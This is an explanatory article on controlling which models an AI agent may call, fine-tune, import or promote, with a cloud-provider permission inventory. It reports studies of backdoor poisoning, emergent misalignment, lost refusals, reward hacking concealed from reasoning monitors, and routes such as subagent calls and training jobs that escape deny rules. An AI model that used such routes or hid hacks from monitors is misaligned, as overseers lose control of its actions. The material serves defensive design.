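# Controlling which models an AI agent may call, fine-tune or train

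## What it means for an agent to call or train a model

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. Some actions involve other models. For example, an agent can send a hard question to a larger model, start a job that trains a smaller one, or write its own training code. Deciding which of these an agent may do is a form of access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may use what. This kind of access control has no settled name or standard of its own. Practitioners write about it as least privilege, model access control or fine-tuning permissions.

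The agent runtime is the software around the model. It holds the credentials, checks each proposed action and executes it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, describe it as a pipeline that includes a prompt builder, a parser for the model's output, a dispatcher that starts tools and a permission gate. In the agents they studied, which run on a user's own machine, every part has the same privileges as the whole runtime, so nothing inside it stops a fault in one part from spreading to the others.

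A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Invocation, also called inference, means sending input to a model and receiving its output, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset and produces new weights.

An adapter has a similar effect but needs only a small set of added weights, stored separately from the original file. In the common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a layer of the original model is a matrix W with d rows and k columns. The adapter supplies two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where r is small, and the layer uses W + BA in place of W. With d and k at 4,096 and r at 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Because the adapter leaves the original file unchanged, an operator who verifies only that file will miss the adapter.

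The running example is an invented support agent that sorts 20,000 customer tickets a day with a small model and sends 5% of them to a large one. Once a month, it proposes fine-tuning the small model. At one call per ticket, a 30-day month includes 600,000 calls to the small model, 30,000 to the large one and one training proposal.

### The path of one request

Suppose the small model cannot classify a ticket about a disputed refund and needs to call the large model. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a model never executes anything itself. It outputs a structured request, which in this case contains the name of a tool that calls the large model and the ticket text as an argument. The application's code then runs the operation and returns the result. OpenAI documents the same arrangement for its models. The request can stop at five points on the way.

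1. **The tool list.** The runtime tells the model which tools exist. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context, as Anthropic states in its permissions guide, so the model has nothing to call.
2. **The runtime's check.** Anthropic lists six steps for Claude Code, in this order: hooks (scripts that the developer attaches), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and a function of the developer's own that decides whatever remains. A hook, a deny rule or the final function can block the call. An ask rule sends it to the final function for confirmation.
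3. **The network.** An approved call still has to leave the machine, and a firewall or proxy can refuse the connection. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design that the network company Cloudflare published, wants this layer to fail independently of the runtime, so that a request exploiting a bug in one still meets the rules of the other.
4. **The provider's server.** Anthropic's *Claude API errors* gives a code for each kind of refusal: 413 for a request that is too large, 401 for a bad or expired key, 402 for a billing problem, 403 for a key without permission for the resource, 404 for a resource the server cannot find, and 429 for a rate limit. A spending limit that the customer set usually comes back as 400, the code for a malformed request, so an operator who watches only for 403 and 429 will overlook it.
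5. **The large model.** It may decline to answer, and Anthropic's interface reports this as a "refusal". That outcome depends on the model's training and on the wording of the request, which makes it a poor substitute for access control.

An instruction in the small model's prompt not to call the large one does not add a sixth point. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that a prompt affects what the model attempts but not what the runtime allows. Silverlock agrees, arguing that text hidden in the data an agent reads can redirect the model.

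Operators have the most control at the second point, but it is easy to misconfigure. If an early step approves a call, the call never reaches the developer's function at the end, so a safety check there may rarely run. One permission mode skips all prompts. Anthropic warns that a list of allowed tools restricts nothing in that mode, although deny rules and hooks still apply.

Starting a subagent (a second model session that works for the first) needs no approval by default, and is allowed even in the mode that automatically denies any action that would prompt for approval. A user who expects that mode to refuse everything they did not list would still have an agent that can call other models. A deny rule can name the model in a subagent call, but it compares only literal text. A rule against the short name "opus" does not match a call that uses the same model's full identifier or leaves the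 model unspecified.

Some calls bypass the runtime's check. Anthropic can run tools such as web search and code execution on its own servers, and one request from the application may trigger several searches or executions before any response comes back. The runtime approves the tool once, when enabling it, and usually receives details of the individual calls only after they have run.

Faults in the code also matter. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loader that runs a plug-in's setup code before the permission gate checks it. The gate works, but too late to stop the setup code from running.

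### The older ideas behind the controls

Most of the vocabulary for judging such a path is decades older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use an untrusted program, the "service", without it passing the customer's data to its owner. He noted that a service with memory can collect data and hand it over later, or write a file for its owner to pick up. Less obviously, it can encode information in its bill or in the load it puts on the machine.

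Two of his rules apply to models almost unchanged. A confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next, and any program it calls that the customer does not trust must also be confined.

When the support agent sends a ticket to the large model, the text goes to another company's server. If that company stores prompts, confining the agent alone does little to protect the ticket. Calling the small model does not change its weights, so the model file retains nothing from the ticket. But fine-tuning it on last month's tickets can leave traces of them in the model file, which is then used to answer every later customer.

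Lampson was concerned with data leaks. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for access in general. The best known is least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. For the support agent, it would mean a credential that can invoke two named models and do nothing else.

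Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, which bases access on permission rather than exclusion, that credential should list the models the agent may call. Suppose the provider releases a third, expensive model. If the credential lists only forbidden models, the agent can call the new one on the first day, and nobody notices because nothing breaks. If it lists permitted models, the call fails and somebody complains. A third principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings to designers and said explicitly that they were not absolute rules.

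Least privilege assumes that someone knows in advance what the job needs. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues), an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argues that this assumption holds for conventional software but fails for agents, which work out their steps as they go. The objection is strong for an open-ended assistant but much weaker for an agent that does the same job 20,000 times a day.

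The confused deputy is a different failure, in which every program involved has only the privileges it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Hardy's time at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The code that wrote the output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler that permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler had both its own authority and its user's, and no way to express which one it was using.

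A runtime with one powerful key is in the same position as the compiler. A customer might write in a ticket that the matter requires the most expensive model, and give its name. The small model copies the name into its proposed call, the runtime attaches the company's key, and the provider's server accepts the call because the key is valid. The customer has then spent the company's money on a model the company never meant customers to choose.

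Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and authorises its use. The capability tokens in some current agent systems descend from this idea. If the runtime held a capability for the large model alone, a name taken from a ticket would be of no use to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in a formal setting, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capability systems and ordinary access control differ fundamentally, so the choice between them is not just a matter of notation.

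Hardy's user destroyed the billing file without having permission to write to it. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) provides terms for this. Permission is what the rules let a program do directly, while authority is every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission.

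Suppose the support agent has no permission to start a fine-tuning job, but can write to the folder of labelled tickets that a scheduled job uses to retrain the small model. The agent then has authority over the weights of the model that sorts the tickets, but an audit of its permissions would not show that it can affect training. Miller and Shapiro remark that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. Least authority is the useful reading for an agent that can reach other models and other agents.

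Authority is also harder to measure than permission. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to estimate what a program could bring about. The first considers only how permissions are arranged and treats every program as hostile. It can reliably rule out some effects, but can only show that others might be possible. The second also considers how some programs behave, which gives a tighter estimate. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of these notions for a small programming language. The tighter estimate is sound for a short script that forwards only one kind of request, because a reviewer can read the script. There is no comparable assurance about how a language model will behave, so an estimate of an agent's authority should not assume that the model will behave well.

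### Four separate acts

"Access to a model" can cover four acts with quite different consequences. The refund ticket illustrates one of them, invoking a model, which can cost money and disclose data but does not change the model.

Creating changed weights includes training from scratch, fine-tuning, and merging an adapter into a model. An agent can do this without seeing the weights, by submitting data and a job to a provider and receiving a name for the resulting model. Saltzer and Schroeder counted unauthorised modification as a separate violation from unauthorised reading, and observed that an intruder can change information without seeing it. A rule that stops an agent from downloading weights therefore does not stop it from altering them.

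Someone can also upload a model or an adapter that another party trained. No training job runs in the company's account, so limits on training jobs don't apply, and the company may know nothing about the training data.

Promotion makes a newly trained model the one that answers real requests. This may only require editing one line of configuration, so that the name "ticket-sorter" points to version 8 instead of version 7. The edit changes no weights and uses no training hardware, but a different model now sorts 20,000 tickets a day.

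An agent that is only permitted to fine-tune produces a file that sits unused, but one that can import and promote models can replace the small model without permission to fine-tune. These actions sometimes overlap. Some inference servers load an adapter when an ordinary request names it, so a call that looks like invocation in the logs runs on weights from elsewhere.

The support agent's monthly proposal requires two of the acts, creation and then promotion. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, under which a lock needs two keys held by different people, is a reason to give permission for each act to a different party. The agent also runs on the small model, so whoever promotes a new version is choosing the model that will write next month's proposal.

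## Why changing a model's weights needs its own permission

Some providers define calling a model and fine-tuning it as separate permissions, but the support agent could still hold a single credential that lets it do both to the small model. The security case for separating the two rests on five claims: a change to the weights outlasts the session that caused it, it reaches every later user of the model, reviewers cannot easily tell what changed by inspecting the weights, a small amount of data can be enough to cause the change, and its effects can spread beyond the task in the data. Some of these claims are much better supported than others, and most apply to only some kinds of training.

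### How long a change lasts and whom it reaches

Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a ticket, an attack known as prompt injection, and the small model follows it. The next ticket starts from a clean prompt, so the attack affects only one session. Now suppose a larger service, with 50,000 requests a day, promotes a bad model to production and finds out after a week. By then the model has given 350,000 answers.

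Many of those answers may be good. The number of bad ones is the daily volume, times the days until discovery, times the share of requests on which the model goes wrong. If that share is 1%, the week's total is 3,500 bad answers. If the model goes wrong only on a cue that occurs in one request in 10,000, the total is 35. But such a rare fault is harder to notice, and over a year it would produce 1,825 bad answers.

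However, other changes can also last and affect every user. A bad edit to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions for every request, could spoil the same 350,000 answers. So could a false note in a memory that all sessions share, or an altered tool. Persistence and reach are therefore reasons to control every lasting change to a shared component, not just changes to weights.

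Changes to a model's weights are harder to inspect and repair than changes to a system prompt. A reviewer can compare two versions of a prompt line by line and delete the bad line. Comparing two versions of a model can yield millions of changed numbers, and the reviewer can't remove a bad habit by deleting any one of them. The operator can go back to the old file, if somebody kept it, but that also discards the useful part of the training. Nor does it fix a second model that someone has meanwhile trained on the first one's answers. Whether weights deserve stricter treatment than prompts therefore depends on the other three claims.

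### Effects outside the trained task

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code and found that its behavior also got worse on unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training, the model praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, according to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

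Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether insecure code was a special case. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and produced correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each field. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers and scored the resulting models on 44 other questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

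Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct sets did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obvious ones, so skimming the data could miss the problem. Reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training favors the high-scoring answers, also produced broad misalignment when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

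Causing misalignment took a lot of bad data, though. In datasets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, while for code, 75% of the examples had to be bad. Ordinary human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model also became slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Models also differ enormously in how far the effect spreads. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, which gave 104 adapters. They tested each one for eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions from the same field as the training data. For each behavior they measured the share *r* of coherent answers that showed it, before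 and after training, and calculated

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before).

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer shows the behavior. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the shift was close to zero.

The two newest models had the lowest averages, but this doesn't show that developers have solved the problem. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 but still shifted by 0.425 on deception, which would raise a base rate of 50% to about 71%. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but Domingues and colleagues suspect this is because of its unusual architecture. Their adapters altered the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have had less effect. They also trained each combination only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs.

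Their comparison with older tests matters more to someone who has to approve a model. Most studies score a fine-tuned model on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose. Fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset produced a score of 0.00 on those questions across the eight open models, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18, which an operator who ran only those questions would have missed.

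Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as mysterious as its name suggests. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether it is really "emergent" from the base model's perspective, and criticizes existing studies for using data and training methods too varied to form a systematic picture. That criticism is fair, but whether the misalignment is truly emergent matters little for permissions. An operator who asks for a model to sort tickets and gets one that also deceives people has a problem either way.

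These experiments trained models on full answers, while the support agent's monthly job trains on ticket labels, so the results don't measure how mislabelled tickets would affect a model. But they show that testing a newly trained model only on ticket sorting is too narrow a check.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that later fine-tuning can undo this training even when the new data are harmless, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four more papers for the same finding.

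*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker result. The models it tested initially gave almost no unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. Fine-tuning them on 100 harmless examples raised the share of unsafe answers to as much as 85.7%. In the same experiments, accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a test of general ability would have given little warning.

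An operator cannot prevent the loss of safety by screening out suspicious examples, because a few odd examples are not responsible for it. Guo and colleagues compared examples whose effect on the weights conflicted strongly with the safety training, examples that conflicted little, and examples chosen at random. All three sets did comparable damage.

They trace the damage to the last layers of the network. In the fine-tuned model, the internal signal for refusing still grows from layer to layer, but the signal for complying starts earlier and ends up higher. Since the refusal signal remains, repair is easy. Training on a few safety examples restores refusals, and forcing the answer to begin with a refusal-style phrase can halve the share of unsafe answers without any training.

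These results are in some tension with those of Domingues and colleagues, whose models stayed almost unchanged after training on good answers. The training method may explain part of the difference. They used LoRA adapters throughout, and Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduces the early loss of refusals, although the protection weakens as the training set grows. The models and data also differed, so an operator should not rely on LoRA as a safeguard without testing the particular model.

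If a model loses its tendency to refuse harmful requests, how much that matters depends on the model's job. A model that only picks one of 30 ticket categories can do little to help anyone cause harm. The loss becomes serious if the company later reuses that model to write replies to customers, and the person who approved the ticket sorter would have had no reason to test for it.

### How little data is enough

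In Wang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment appeared only when at least a quarter of the data was wrong. Planting one specific behavior takes far less bad data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

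Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-weight model.

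Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and varying the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface. The Llama model behaved normally on prompts without the trigger.

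Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviors, and an attack that makes an agent take a particular harmful action in a particular situation might need more data. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and they did not test whether a backdoor from early training would survive the safety training that developers normally add. A company that fine-tunes a finished model can rely less on later training to weaken or remove a backdoor, because fine-tuning is often the last step before use.

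Suppose the support agent's monthly job trained on all 600,000 tickets, and 250 of them, or one in 2,400, were poisoned. (The figure of 250 comes from training from scratch, so it only illustrates the scale.) A reviewer who read 1,000 tickets at random would have a 1 − (1 − 1/2,400)^1,000, or about 34%, chance of seeing at least one poisoned ticket. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 7,200 tickets, and would still have to recognize the poisoned one on sight.

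Who can write the training data matters as much as how much of it there is. In the experiments, the attacker controlled both the request and the answer. A customer controls only the text of a ticket, because somebody else assigns the label. An agent with write access to the folder of labelled tickets controls both, as the attacker did.

### What reviewers can see

Even a reviewer who read every training example could miss a trait that the model will learn from them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that never mention it. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every output that contains anything except numbers and separators,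 and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes says it is the cat.

Nief and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 examples per dataset and confirmed the effect but found it fragile. It was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes (rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of an adapter. It also depended on the prompt. Before training, 8.9% of a Qwen model's answers mentioned wolves. After training at rank 32, 50.4% did with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% did without a system prompt.

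They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behavior, and it does look like a poor method of attack. They also call it an artifact of LoRA, which is less reassuring because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, and OpenAI does not disclose how that interface trains models. A company has little reason to fear every list of numbers, but if it trains on another model's output, it has some reason to record which model produced it.

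Testing the finished model, the natural alternative to reading the data, can miss misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers moved the same questions to a maritime setting, such as a fishing trip instead of a road trip, it gave misaligned answers in up to 8.7% of cases.

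With insecure code the gap was wider. They trained GPT-4o on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, and for every mix up to 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. Then they added a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, and the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. They call this conditional misalignment. Insecure code with an educational framing, which had looked harmless in the original study, also caused conditional misalignment in GPT-4.1.

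This changes how to read reports that misaligned models are easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misalignment to 0.1%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that their model recovered after 40 examples of good financial advice and that a second round of bad advice no longer affected it. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice affected the model again.

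Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 examples of good chat. Their models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled code. A repaired model may well be better than a spoiled one, but an operator who kept the old weights has little reason to choose repair over restoring them.

Auditors have better tools than a list of questions. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalties or excessive deference to the user, that they do not disclose when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped, but were less effective overall. Success varied greatly with how the behavior was planted, which an operator who receives an unfamiliar model may not know.

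*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a detection method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept the seven that showed their hidden behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. This is a sensible way to test a method, but it means the perfect score covers only behaviors that appear reliably once someone knows the trigger.

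Misalignment can sometimes also be detected inside the model. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found a "toxic persona" feature whose activity separated all their misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data were bad, while the ordinary tests still showed 0% misalignment. But they knew what they were looking for and could compare a model before and after a short training run. A company that fine-tunes through a provider's interface usually cannot look inside the model.

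A common argument against restricting training is that a private copy gives no answers if nobody uses it, so an agent should be free to train as many copies as it likes and need permission only to promote one. The argument is right about reach, since none of the 350,000 answers could be given without a promotion. A spending limit may be the only control needed for an experiment that uses data the agent is already allowed to read and runs in an environment with no route to promotion.

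However, if the model might be promoted, this argument relies on the promotion test to catch every bad model. The fish model would have passed that test. Unlimited training also lets an agent submit more bad models, which makes it more likely that one will pass. If a test misses 5% of bad models and an agent submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, assuming the misses are independent. Limiting who may train, and on which data, reduces the number of submissions. Separating training from promotion is still worthwhile as a second barrier.

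### The grader as a weak point

In reinforcement learning, the choice of what to grade changes the model, as the training data does. Google measured how training that acted directly on a model's written reasoning affected reward hacking in one run. Reward hacking is earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused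 the change.

An operator who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for mentions of hacking would have seen a large improvement while the model's behavior got worse. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's stated policy, which is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

Some production models have been trained on their reasoning by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought (CoT, the model's written reasoning) to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function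 would probably have exposed the error. A check of that size would miss an 8% fault only about once in 4,000 tries. But it would have missed an earlier error at Anthropic 99% of the time, because that error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples.

Nobody has shown that Anthropic's mistakes did much damage. Redwood guesses that they are not the main reason Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. The mistakes are still limited evidence for a separate permission, because specialists with every incentive to get this right trained their models in a way they did not intend and took a long time to notice. Together with Google's figures, they also suggest that permission to start a training job is too narrow. An agent allowed to edit the grader has authority over the weights even if someone else starts the job.

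### Which training the permission should cover

Anyone with a suitable graphics processor (GPU) and a copy of an open model can train whatever they like, whatever a company's access rules say. The hardware doesn't have to be powerful, because the models can be small. Wang and colleagues cite work that studied emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights. The permission would therefore fail if its purpose were to keep badly trained models from existing.

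Permission to change a model's weights governs only what an identity can do with the company's data, its accounts and the models its customers use. A model trained outside the company affects those customers only if somebody imports it and promotes it to production, so the permission has to cover imports as well as training jobs. Inside the company, an agent on a machine with a GPU and internet access can download a model and write its own training code. A rule that covers only the provider's fine-tuning service would not stop this.

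The case for a separate permission is strongest when outsiders or the agent itself can write the fine-tuning data. Poisoning a model this way takes few examples, and the model still looks normal in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues demonstrated such poisoning on a commercial fine-tuning service. The case is next strongest for training on answers that nobody has checked. It is well established that the effects of this training can spread to other behavior, but the spread varies so much between models that each needs its own tests.

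Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless, checked data involves no attacker, and refusals are easy to restore, so the evidence supports retesting after every run more than strictly limiting who may start one. There is less evidence for reinforcement learning, and it comes from large laboratories, but it justifies putting the grader under the same permission as the training job.

The support agent's monthly job belongs in the strictest group, even though it only sorts tickets, because customers write its training text and the agent can write to the folder that holds the labels. If the company removed that write access and had someone else check the labels, the job would carry much less risk, with no change to the permission that starts it.

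## Listing every way an agent can reach a model

Removing the support agent's write access to the labelled tickets closes one route to the small model's weights. To find out whether others are open, the company needs an inventory, a table with one row per route. Each row lists the credential, the action it allows (invoking, creating, importing or promoting a model), the models it covers and the endpoint, which is the address where a server accepts that kind of request. Most of the work is reading permissions closely, because the name of a role or key is a poor guide to what it allows.

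### The procedure

1. Find every credential that the agent can read or use. It can read any key in its environment variables or configuration files, including one left over from an old prototype. It can use some credentials without reading them, such as the runtime's key, the cloud identity attached to its machine and the keys inside its tools.
2. Expand each credential into individual permissions. A role is a named bundle of permissions, and one identity may have several roles, some of them inherited from the whole organization. Replace each wildcard with the actions it covers.
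3. Assign each permission to one of the four acts, and write down the models and endpoints. If the permission names no model, the entry is "any".
4. Work out what else each permission leads to. It might reveal another credential, start a job that runs under a stronger identity, or change a file that a training job reads. Take whatever turns up through steps 2 and 3 as well, until nothing new appears.
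5. Add the routes that need no credential, such as a shell on a machine that can run a model.
6. Try the important entries with the agent's own credentials. Then decide for each row whether to allow the route, close it or give it to someone else.

Step 4 turns a list of permissions into an estimate of authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, which can be much broader. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, the guide to the service formerly called Vertex AI, describes permission to create a custom training job as "highly privileged". The job runs under a separate identity, not with the rights of whoever started it. The default identity is one that Google manages, and it can read and write stored files, query databases, call models, start tuning jobs and deploy models. An agent with only this permission could do all of that through the job's code.

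Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has a similar problem. According to Microsoft, the Cognitive Services Contributor role cannot call a model through Microsoft's login system, but it can view and copy the account's keys. In its guide to Foundry, its current platform for models and agents, Microsoft warns that a key gives full access whatever the holder's role. Yet a sample custom role in the same guide, meant "to only allow building Agents", includes permission to list the keys. If an account accepts keys, the sample role therefore appears to allow far more than building agents.

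### Routes besides the direct call

A single permission can give an agent many routes to a model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from several companies through a service called Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists ten kinds of resource for the action InvokeModel, including ready-made models, fine-tuned and imported ones, marketplace models and prompt routers. If a policy grants the action on all resources, the agent can also call any model that someone imports later.

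A prompt router picks a model for each request, so the caller names the router and may not know which model it picks. The router's row in the inventory should list every model it can pick, and the right to create routers needs a separate row.

Batch jobs process many inputs from a file, and AWS, Google and OpenAI give them a separate permission. A single job could contain the support agent's 600,000 monthly tickets, but a limit on the number of requests might count it as one request. OpenAI customers can set the permissions for model requests and fine-tuning in a custom role, but not the one for batch jobs.

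Tools that call models internally are harder to spot. Bedrock has separate actions for invoking an agent, a tool, or a flow (a prepared chain of prompts and other steps), and AWS lists no further permission that the caller needs for them. An agent without the InvokeModel permission might therefore still reach a model through another agent or a flow that a colleague built.

OpenAI's permissions leave a comparable gap. One entry, "model capabilities", covers chat completions, audio, embeddings and images. The Responses API, another way to get answers from a model, has its own entry, and so does the Assistants feature. An operator who withholds only "model capabilities" leaves the other two available. Tools built by the operator's own company, such as a ticket search that summarizes its results, appear in no provider's list. To find out whether they call a model, someone has to read their code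 or watch their outgoing connections.

A marketplace subscription brings in a model that another company trained, so it belongs with importing. AWS lists no resource types for the action that creates a marketplace endpoint, so a policy that grants it must do so for all resources. The model entry for that action's row can only be "any". Weights can also arrive through an import job or a job that copies a custom model between accounts.

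An agent that can run shell commands may be able to run a model itself, without going through a provider. For each machine where the agent can run commands, the inventory should record whether there is a GPU, whether the disk holds model files and whether the machine can download more. It should also record whether the agent can rent cloud machines, since that would let it add a GPU later. If the company runs its own inference server, the entry for that server should say whether a request can name an adapter to load.

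### How the providers divide the permissions

The four large providers all define separate permissions for invoking and training models, but their ready-made roles often combine the two. The last AWS row covers Mantle, a newer Bedrock service whose actions AWS lists separately.

| Service | Invoke | Create or import weights | Deploy | Watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | "Request" on model capabilities | "Write" on fine-tuning | No separate entry | The project member role has both, plus write access to files |
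| Microsoft Azure OpenAI (classic portal) | Cognitive Services OpenAI User | Cognitive Services OpenAI Contributor | Cognitive Services OpenAI Contributor | One role both trains and deploys |
| Microsoft Foundry | Foundry User | Foundry Owner, or Foundry User plus Foundry Account Owner | Foundry Account Owner or Foundry Owner | An account key bypasses the roles |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | endpoints.predict | tuningJobs.create, customJobs.create, models.upload | endpoints.deploy | The Editor role can call models, run custom training jobs, upload models and deploy them |
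| AWS Bedrock | InvokeModel | CreateModelCustomizationJob, CreateModelImportJob | CreateCustomModelDeployment | InvokeModel is "Read", but batch invocation is "Write" |
| AWS Bedrock Mantle | CreateInference | CreateFineTuningJob, CreateCustomizedModel | AssociateCustomizedModel, which ties a model to a project | Every action in this row is "Write" |

Azure's older roles most clearly separate calling a model from training or deploying one. An OpenAI User can call any model already deployed on the resource but cannot upload training data, train models or deploy them. Foundry User, which Microsoft calls the least-privilege role in Foundry, is broader because it also lets its holder build agents in a project.

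Microsoft says that fine-tuning in Foundry requires both data-plane rights (to use a resource) and control-plane rights (to manage it), but the only control-plane step it names is deployment. It is therefore unclear whether someone with only the Foundry User role can start a training job, even though they cannot deploy the resulting model. A company that relies on this role should check this with a test account.

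Role names are also confusing. Foundry User used to be called Azure AI User, and Microsoft's *What's new in Azure RBAC documentation* lists an update to the Foundry roles under May 2026. Old names may still appear, but the role IDs have not changed, so the inventory should record the ID. Microsoft tells customers not to use roles whose names begin with "Cognitive Services" in Foundry, but recommends one of them for running managed compute deployments.

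Microsoft says not to use the Azure AI Developer role for Foundry, despite its name. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for AI + machine learning* lists the role with a wildcard covering every OpenAI data action.

None of the current ready-made roles in the table lets its holder train a model but not deploy it. Microsoft did separate these permissions in LUIS, an older language service, whose writer role allows every action on an app except a short list that includes publishing it. A company that wants the same separation for its language models will probably have to write a custom role.

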